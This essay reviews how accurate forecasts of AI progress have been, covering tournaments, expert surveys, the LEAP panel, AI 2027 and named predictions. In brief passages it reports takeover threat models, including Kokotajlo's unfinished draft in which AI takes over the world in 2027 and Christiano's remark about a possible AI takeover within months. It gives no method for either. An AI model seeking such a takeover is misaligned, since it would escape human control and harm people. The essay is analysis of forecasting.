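In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly about politics. The others were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. Participants made their forecasts between June and October, and by mid-2025 FRI could score 38 of the 172 questions, according to its paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

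Four of those were about tests of AI: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects), QuALITY (reading comprehension) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

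| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question alone, these forecasts have Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so general caution about technology can't explain their low forecasts for AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million.

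Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or assuming that the current trend would continue. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still did not beat the trend rule. This favours extrapolation as a starting point, although the result covers all the topics together, including many where little changed.

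AI researchers also underestimated AI progress that summer. Katja Grace surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In the 2022 survey, about 740 researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay. Alexander checked their answers the following year in *Through a Glass Darkly* and found that AI had reached nine milestones earlier than the median forecast and none later.

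That count exaggerates the error. The earliest median in the survey was 2024, so by 2023 milestones could have arrived early but none could have been late. Checking forecasts before their dates arrive makes forecasters seem to underestimate progress more than they do, because it can find only the forecasts that were too slow.

The ranges are better evidence. The researchers had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of being met so soon, whereas well-calibrated forecasters would have had only about three such surprises across all 32 milestones. Some of the respondents' mistakes were about what AI could already do. The program Pluribus had beaten champion poker players in 2019, but the median researcher expected this in 2027. ChatGPT appeared about three months after the survey and met five milestones that the researchers had placed four to ten years away.

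The forecasts in the 2016 survey of 352 researchers were much more accurate. By Alexander's count, the researchers put six milestones too early and six too late, and only one outcome fell outside their 90% ranges. He doubts that this was skill. In the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later, as if respondents were partly choosing a wait that sounded reasonable, such as a few years for an easy task and decades for a hard one. The waits they chose in 2016 happened to be about right.

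The researchers' answers also depended on the wording. Their median forecast was 2061 for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 for when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

Alexander's verdict that the 2016 survey was "just right" is now out of date. The researchers surveyed expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but it had not done so when Alexander wrote. They expected AI to take until 2066 to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal, which was about forty years too late.

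Forecasters on Metaculus made errors in both directions too. In 2019 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy paid for a tournament there with 111 questions about AI progress, of which 69 had clear answers by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found no overall bias. The forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They may have slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as technology companies' share prices, though that could be chance.

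This could mean that AI improves on tests faster than people expect while its wider effects arrive more slowly. Prieto is wary of that reading. The questions about computing power were largely about supercomputers that run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period depends on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also closed before ChatGPT or soon after it. The forecasts were not very good in either direction. On a scale where a forecaster who knows nothing scores zero, they averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all Metaculus questions that ask for a number.

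### Forecasts since late 2024

People who followed AI closely predicted 2025 quite well. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). The respondents were not typical, since most found the survey through the site's newsletter or X posts, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

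| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: AI research problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% (first reported as 66.3%) | 86% |
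| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

On the five benchmarks, the ranges contained the outcome about 81% of the time on average, almost exactly as often as they should. The FrontierMath median was nearly perfect partly by luck. OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while the survey was open. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards, so the errors partly cancelled out. Epoch's reviewer had expected a score clearly above 50% and thought 75% was a reasonable forecast.

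The respondents' forecasts were less accurate on questions other than benchmarks. They expected about half the revenue that AI companies went on to earn, and roughly three times the actual level of public concern. Their median probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own danger ratings for its models were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for help with biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, which gives those medians a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time.

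Carlini (2025) collected 90% ranges from his readers on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, from the value of the leading companies to whether a robot could do the laundry. It was too early to score the answers, so he analysed their distribution, which can also reveal overconfidence. If one reader's 90% range for a number lies entirely above another's, at least one of them will be wrong however fast AI improves, so both optimists and pessimists have reason to widen their ranges.

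FRI now runs a more ambitious project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has surveyed a fixed group every month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts as much-cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at AI companies and people who work on policy. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explained their answers in writing. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The August and September 2025 round included 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025).

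Events overtook several of the panel's forecasts within months. The table draws on Murphy and colleagues; two later FRI reports, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*; and Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

| Question | When the panel answered | Median forecast | Result so far |
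|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by 2030 | 2025 | 75% (experts), 50% (public) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Nov–Dec 2025 | 14% (experts) | at least 33%, soon after the survey closed |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Apr–May 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
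| Share of work done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 2025 | about 4% | 5.7% |

The programming result is less dramatic than it looks. A commenter on FRI's report pointed out that the score came from only 15 problems, so a single problem moves it by almost seven points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five of them, or 33%. The best earlier models had each solved only one, but together they had solved three different problems, two fewer than GPT-5.2. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, which would be eight problems on a set of that size. Either score matches or beats the 33% that the median expert expected for 2030.

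Checking forecasts early is a problem here too, because by 2026 AI can already have exceeded a forecast for 2030 but can't yet have fallen short of it. The median expert on the panel also expected driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, and 15% of adults to use AI for companionship every day by then. Both forecasts could still prove too high.

For one widely quoted LEAP result, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose each description of AI progress, including "slow" and "rapid", at the end of 2030. The average answers were 28% for "slow" and 23% for "rapid". FRI first reported these figures as the chances experts gave to slow and rapid progress by 2030. But an expert could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. Readers objected, and FRI revised its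 wording, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*.

### The surprise in mathematics

The largest errors concerned unsolved problems in mathematics. In December 2024, Grace's team surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences. According to Todd, the researchers' median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium problems in 2000 as the most important in the field. OpenAI released its proof for one of them, the Navier-Stokes problem, in September 2026, and Alpöge and Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November.

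The LEAP experts came closer. In late summer 2025, their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%.

A forecast of 60% for something that happens gets a Brier score of 0.16, which is respectable, but the score is a poor measure of how well the experts predicted the timing. If they thought the event was equally likely in every year up to 2040, given that it had not happened yet, their 60% implied a chance of only about 7% by November 2026. On the same assumption, a median of 2054 implies a 4% to 5% chance in the first two years. Most respondents probably thought the chance would rise as AI improved, so they would have given even lower chances for 2026.

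These conversions and the medians are both rough. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that respondents give a few dates with probabilities, and analysts must fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. Different choices produce different medians, but probably no sensible method would bring 2054 close to 2026.

Todd gave a 7% chance of such a solution by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having the insight needed for something new. Many sceptics relied on the same distinction, but in mathematics the gap closed in about a year.

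Some people did expect rapid gains. In 2025, traders in a small play-money market, *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath*, gave a 57% chance that AI would reach that score by the end of 2026. Part of that 57% was for 2025, which would have been too early.

### Why the forecasts were too low

Todd's comparison, from October 2026, covers about 18 months. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and that experts underestimated it less. He has a stake in this, since critics had accused him of repeating company hype when he argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. But he also scored five forecasts he had made for the LEAP panel. Three were within his stated ranges or still on course to be, and two were much too slow. He had expected models to reach 32% on FrontierMath and 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, and they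 had passed both figures a year earlier.

One of the two mistakes he mainly blames for his errors is that he often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, because in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. The panel seems to have leaned further towards the slow trend, even a year later. When it forecast the 80% time horizon in spring 2026, the longest horizon on record was 1.5 hours. To reach the experts' 3.4 hours by the end of December, the horizon would have to double about every seven months, the rate METR originally estimated in March 2025. METR had already published a doubling time of 4.3 months for models released since 2023, which would have given nearly six hours, close to Todd's forecast of six.

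His other mistake was to think in percentage points. He writes that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%. Suppose a model's odds of answering correctly quadruple every six months. If it starts at 2%, it will score about 8% after six months, 25% after a year, 57% after eighteen months and 84% after two years. Someone who expected the first gain of about six points to repeat every six months would predict only around 25% after two years.

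FrontierMath roughly followed this pattern. The best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to about 40% at the end of 2025, which multiplied the odds of a correct answer by more than 30. At the same growth rate, the score would have reached about 95% by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September. But similar reasoning led some respondents to the AI Digest survey to overestimate progress on SWE-bench Verified. They argued that scores climb quickly through the middle of a benchmark's range.

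Some forecasting errors came from the questions. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* acknowledges that the AI Digest survey listed the best Cybench score as 35%, when a government institute had already measured 45%. This 10-point difference may account for half of the 20-point miss.

The figure for AI-assisted work may have a similar flaw. Murphy and colleagues told the LEAP panel that AI assisted 2% of work hours in late 2024, so a forecast of 4% meant a doubling. A later version of the same research put the starting figure between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If Todd's 5.7% belongs to the same series, AI's share of work grew about 1.4-fold from that midpoint, less than the doubling the panel expected. Among the forecasts Todd presents as underestimates, this is the only one about how widely people use AI, and it may have overestimated growth.

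Even forecasters with good records found 2026 hard to predict. On 14 January 2026, Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, predicted that the best 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By early March she thought this forecast was much too conservative, and by November models had reached about 40 hours.

LEAP's members have raised their expectations of AI. In spring 2026 they answered a question from the first survey again, about AI's importance in 2040. On its scale, level 7 is a "technology of the decade", like credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts. Superforecasters now expect models to pass an eight-hour 80% horizon in 2028, two years earlier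 than experts do. At the pace in METR's November update, a doubling every 3.6 months, the 80% horizon would grow from three hours to eight in about five months.

### How much the scores can show

Forecasters made fewer separate mistakes than the long list of missed benchmarks suggests. If the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would put the chance of all four happening at about one in 32,000. But one improvement in language models can raise scores on every test at once. If the outcomes were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four would equal the smallest single probability, 2.3%, or one in 43. Similarly, ChatGPT alone accounted for five of the nine early milestones in Alexander's check, and most of Todd's examples depend on whether the speed-up of 2024 would continue. Forecasters clearly missed that speed-up, but we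 can't tell from the scores how often they would miss others, or whether they would notice a slowdown.

Organisers also choose questions they can score. Benchmark results are published on known dates, but nobody publishes a monthly figure for how much a hospital has reorganised around AI. AI companies can train models for the tests that forecasters watch. Naam's calculation of the gap between METR's horizons and those OpenAI and Google measured internally shows how far test results can exceed performance on the work they are meant to represent. The record is therefore best for capability on checkable tasks, and there is too little evidence to tell whether people underestimate AI's diffusion or effects. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large change in employment or output by 2026, and so far they have been right.

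Superforecasters may also be less reliable on this subject than their title implies. Most on the LEAP panel qualified by finishing in the top 2% in a year of a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency, with questions about world politics. Most dramatic political events that could happen in a given year do not, so forecasters who expect little change are usually right. The same habit leads to large errors when a quantity doubles every few months. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that researchers writing in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* analysed about a million forecasts from four platforms and found them well calibrated overall but biased in some areas of great consequence. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on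 traditional questions, but for them too it remains unknown how far the skill carries over to less familiar kinds of question.

Technical expertise does not guarantee better forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, cites a long-running study in which political experts predicted worse than crude statistical extrapolation. It argues that technology may be easier to predict, because progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar power has been remarkably regular over long periods, even though single breakthroughs are unpredictable. The experts' better results on AI in the 2022 tournament are consistent with this, but the experts still gave most of the outcomes a chance of 25% or less.

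Accuracy about the next year or two also doesn't show who is right about the more distant future. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at everything by 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later. FRI found no correlation in its tournament between short-term accuracy and beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tournament's superforecasters and experts had four months to persuade each other but barely changed their views. Their next questions can be checked in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

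## The record of named predictions and scenarios

Most people hear predictions about AI from individuals rather than panels. Executives, scientists and critics make them in interviews and blog posts, usually without a probability and often without a clear date. A few writers have published year-by-year scenarios detailed enough for others to check.

### Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo published the best known of these scenarios, *What 2026 looks like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He wrote an imagined history of 2022, treated it as fact while he wrote 2023, and continued this way to 2026.

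| What he wrote in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2022: chatbots are "fun to talk to but erratic", and intellectuals consider them shallow | Much the reception ChatGPT got that winter |
| 2024: the US and China fight over chips, with export controls | The US imposed controls in late 2022 |
| 2025: AI matches human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation | It did so in late 2022 |
| 2025: developers care less about bigger models and more about "making them run longer" before they answer | Reasoning models, which do this, arrived in late 2024 |
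| 2026: assistants "finally work for various serious economic tasks" | By February, Anthropic's coding agent was earning over $2.5 billion a year |
| 2024 to 2026: AI propaganda becomes powerful and widespread | No such rise had appeared by April 2025 |

Three of the corrections come from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, where Scott Alexander writes of Kokotajlo, "He got it all right", and then lists the exceptions. By then Alexander was working with Kokotajlo on a sequel, so he was not a neutral judge. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) is more systematic. It grades 35 statements about 2022 to 2024, and its yearly figures add up to 19 correct, nine partly correct or ambiguous, and seven wrong. The share graded entirely correct fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, and five of the seven wrong statements were about 2024.

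Kokotajlo's predictions about society were his least accurate. In his scenario for 2026, the internet has split into four territories, each with its own censorship and propaganda, and American conservatives have built a "Christian Coalition" network with its own email program and payment system. He could extend good trends to predict the size and cost of models, but he had no such trend for how strongly better propaganda tools would affect people's beliefs, so he had to guess. He was more cautious about the economy, and correctly expected that world growth would not accelerate by 2026.

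Kokotajlo later commented that when he wrote the essay, he thought there was an even chance of human-level AI by about 2029, and that in his unfinished draft for 2027, AI takes over the world. Many admirers of the essay had missed this. Readers who expected nothing of the kind for twenty years had told him the story seemed about right. The essay's accuracy up to 2024 is therefore good evidence that he understood how language models would develop, but it hardly tests what he expected next.

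### AI 2027 and the pace of progress

He and four co-authors finished the story in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025. In this scenario, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research greatly, and by early 2028 they are superintelligent.

Critics often treat the title of AI 2027 as a forecast that its scenario would happen in 2027. AI 2027 used 2027 as the modal year, the single most likely one, and the median forecasts behind it were later. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027 itself, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and the rest to later years. The mode is 2027, but the cumulative chance reaches 50% only at the end of 2029. Alexander described the scenario as roughly an "80th percentile" case for speed. This is a fair defence, although naming the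 scenario after a year made the misreading predictable.

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with events. Eli Lifland is a co-author of the scenario and a forecaster with a strong record. The paper estimated a pace for each quantity, where 1 means that reality is keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. For example, the leading AI company in the scenario is worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after the scenario was published. OpenAI was worth that in October, six months after publication, which is a pace of about a third when measured in months.

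| Measure | AI 2027 | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | pace of 1 | 1.04 or 0.66, depending on the curve |
| Speed-up of AI research from using AI | pace of 1 | well behind |

The time horizon has two results because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. Progress was a little ahead of the trajectory implied by the scenario's model, but a third slower than the one shown on the graph.

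*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* puts overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, but a footnote shows that this figure depends on the method of averaging. Seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The mean of all 15 is 75%, and the median is 84%. The forecasters didn't want computing power to count for nearly half, so they averaged within each category first and then across categories, which gives 58% to 66%. This was a sensible choice, and it made their own scenario look less accurate.

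Dividing the months in the scenario by the pace of progress gives the adjusted dates. In the scenario, AI takes over coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 32 months, until December 2027, and superintelligence would move from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029. The authors also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they moved the whole period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

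Others disagreed about what the 65% measured. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) had found that everything predicted for August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September. That is five months of predicted progress in six months, a pace of 83%, though this early check covered the easiest predictions. A critic whose remarks appear on the AI blog Second Thoughts pointed out that the gain in research speed was only 17% of the gain predicted. The critic argued that the 65% mainly reflected benchmark scores and data centres, which are weak evidence of AI's usefulness in the real world. The reply was that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the scenario's prediction.

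The critic was right that one average hides too much. In AI 2027, everything after early 2027 depends on AI speeding up research, so the scenario can be on schedule for revenue and computing power and still fail if that speedup lags. But part of the shortfall came from a revised starting point. Its forecasters later thought that AI had helped researchers less in early 2025 than they had first assumed, so by the end of that year the speedup had only reached the level they had originally assumed for the start.

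By August 2026 the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%. Some of the rise was real progress, but some could have come from changes to the sample. The AI Futures Project, the authors' research group, had dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025. Dropping the benchmark predictions would tend to raise the average, because the SWE-bench prediction had been far off, while dropping the computing predictions would tend to lower it. The two estimates are therefore not strictly comparable.

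The same review found that the scenario had again been less accurate outside the laboratory. In its mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and puts great effort into acquiring chips, but the reviewers saw no sign of this. The scenario also greatly overestimated how many people would name AI as a major concern. Its estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind the best American ones was close, as the gap was about seven months.

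### How the authors' dates moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published unusually detailed accounts of how their forecasts changed. This table gives their median dates for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The dates come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, except those for April 2026, which are approximate and come from Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

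| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when AI 2027 came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | mid-2029 | mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo and his co-authors had never confidently predicted doom in 2027, though newspapers reported their move to 2030 as a retreat from such a prediction. They had pushed their forecast later for several reasons, including corrections to their model and evidence that AI sometimes slowed programmers down. In April 2026 they moved it earlier again, mainly because time horizons were doubling faster than they had thought. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon AI would need to take over a company's coding, from three years to one.

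*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gave median dates for that milestone, the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would happen by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would not happen until after October 2070.

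Within a week of METR publishing its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They define this as AI so capable that a company would choose it alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. They estimated that METR's findings put AI's contribution to the pace of research five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In February, the closely related estimate of how much AI sped up research had been among the measures furthest behind the scenario.

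The forecasts have moved from 2027 to 2030 and partly back in under two years. Honest forecasters should change their minds in both directions, and these forecasters did so publicly and gave their reasons. But even Kokotajlo's version of their August model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress as much as METR's November figures imply. That surprise is a reason to trust the model less, and also to question whether the measurement is too high. METR only guessed at AI's share of the speed-up, and the five-month lead depends on that guess.

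The November post uses several methods to estimate its dates, which range from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of the methods use information from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. One extrapolates from what Anthropic's employees say about their own productivity, another extrapolates from the company's chart of how much research work AI does, and the post's main model keeps only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate for the company. If progress at Anthropic is unusual, or its staff are too optimistic, several of these dates will be wrong together. The post says that it was published quickly and may contain modelling mistakes, but that these are unlikely to change the main conclusion.

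*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other reactions. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano went further than the AI 2027 team and described a possible takeover by AI systems within six to twelve months. Many sceptics remained unconvinced.

### Predictions that were too fast

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as missed, because the number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023 and there was still a shortage. This shows that Hinton's advice was bad, but not whether he was wrong about how well software would read scans.

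In March 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that in three to six months AI would be writing "90 percent of the code", without specifying whose code. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of forecasts, marks this as "False in the relevant sense" and rejects a simple count of lines as the measure. But by September 2026, Narayanan was describing many companies where AI wrote nearly all the code. Amodei's prediction was about a year too early for those companies. Anyone who took him to mean that companies would soon stop needing programmers was more mistaken.

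Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that "we may see the first AI agents" join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. The Ledger marks this as missed too. Most offices had no AI colleagues by December 2025, but Anthropic's coding agent was bringing in revenue at a rate of $500 million a year by that September, which could count as the first agents joining the workforce. The words "may" and "first" make Altman's prediction hard to prove wrong. AI 2027 was more specific, and more accurate, about the same year. It predicted that personal-assistant agents would "struggle to get widespread usage" while specialised coding agents began to change programming.

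Elon Musk has repeated his prediction with a new date. In 2024 he said that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure". He defined superintelligence as AI that is smarter than any human at anything. In METR's November tests, models were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

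The collection grades twelve predictions about 2025. One was correct, one was partly correct, and ten were false or mostly false. Nine of those ten overestimated AI. One forecaster predicted that an agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. According to the collection, people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to expect a lot from AI, so the count is weak evidence of what experts in general believed.

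These people also mostly predicted different things from the panels that underestimated AI. Hinton, Altman and, in effect, Amodei made predictions about work, whereas the panels made predictions about test scores or mathematics. A dozen hand-picked quotations can't establish that people overestimate changes at work and underestimate the technology, but Kokotajlo's two scenarios were also more accurate about the technology than about how people would use it.

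### Predictions that were too slow

Some of the people who follow AI most closely were still too cautious about 2026. Ajeya Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, starting from about five hours for the best model in January. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she went higher in case the faster recent trend continued. Within weeks she thought her forecast was far too low, although no model had yet passed 24 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after its predecessor, had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours. METR had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least once, but only four reliably.

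Her correction may have gone too far. In March she guessed that the horizon on such tasks would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. By November it was about 40 hours, and at METR's latest doubling time it would be around 50 at the end of December. On that projection, her January forecast was too low by a factor of about two, and her March forecast was too high by about the same factor. METR has changed its tasks since then, so the comparison is rough, but it shows how easily a forecaster can overreact to a surprise.

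In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, expected time horizons to double about every 170 days and reach two weeks around the start of 2028. Models had reached one work week by November 2026. At the current pace, they would reach two weeks in about March 2027, roughly nine months earlier than he expected.

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said in 2025 that it was likely "world-class mathematicians emerge in the next one year that are AI based". His prediction, which many people would have called absurd, looks very good after the Erdős, Navier-Stokes and Riemann results, though he may have been some months early, since his one-year window began in 2025. Aidan McLau, another forecaster in the collection, had put a 60% chance on one of OpenAI's o-series models solving a Millennium problem in 2025. That forecast was wrong about the date and the model, but it was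 closer than that of the researchers whose median was 2054.

Sceptics who state clear conditions can do well. Gary Marcus predicted in 2025 that by the end of the year no single AI system would solve more than four of the tasks in his public bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. He was right, and the collection found that AI could perhaps do one of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet with Christiano had equally clear terms. They disagreed about how likely AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Google DeepMind's system settled the question that summer by scoring 35 points out of 42, the gold-medal mark.

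### Can AI outperform people at geopolitical forecasting?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor made a sceptical prediction that is easier to test than most. They said that AI would not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argued that these events depend so heavily on chance that skilled people already forecast them almost as well as possible.

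The claim has been challenged sooner than most of the essay, since AI systems, by Alexander's account, now match or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions. Parity is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation implies, because if people are already near the limit, a good AI system should catch up with them and then have little room to improve. It would therefore not refute their claim, only the claim that AI could not forecast as well as people.

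A narrow lead is harder to interpret. If an event has a true probability *p* and a forecaster says *q*, the expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first term is luck, which no forecaster can remove, and the second is the forecaster's own error. If events have a true probability of 10% and a human team's estimates are off by ten percentage points, the team's average score will be 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10. A perfect forecaster would average 0.09. That lead is only 0.01, but it removes all of the human error. So one can't tell from the size of a lead alone whether it is meaningful.

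Luck also makes such a gap hard to detect. In this example, the perfect forecaster would need about 150 independent questions to build a lead of twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a result seriously. Political questions are often connected, since one war or election can decide several, so in practice the forecaster would need more.

Contests such as ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup compare AI systems with people, but a win alone would not refute the claim. ForecastBench includes many questions about data series, such as share prices, rather than geopolitics. The best of many entrants has usually had luck as well as skill. The claim was also about teams, while a contest may rank AI systems against individuals. To refute it, an AI system would have to beat a trained team clearly over hundreds of new political questions, preferably by a margin agreed in advance to be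 meaningful.

On the evidence so far, the prediction has held, but it is less reassuring to sceptics than it seemed in 2025. An AI system that only matches the best human forecasting team can still answer thousands of questions at once for little money, and most organisations have no such team. AI could therefore change how governments and companies make forecasts even if the prediction always holds.

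### Keeping score fairly

Both enthusiasts and sceptics can find support in this record if they are selective. Enthusiasts remember Schmidt on mathematics and forget Musk, while sceptics remember Hinton on radiologists and forget how many of their own examples of what AI could not do no longer hold. Vague wording also makes it easier for both sides to claim they were right. Julian Schrittwieser forecast that models would work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. This came true early at a 50% success rate, the measure he had used, but at 80% the best time horizon in May was still only 3.1 hours. His forecast was therefore correct, but a critic can still reasonably object that an employee must succeed more than half the time.

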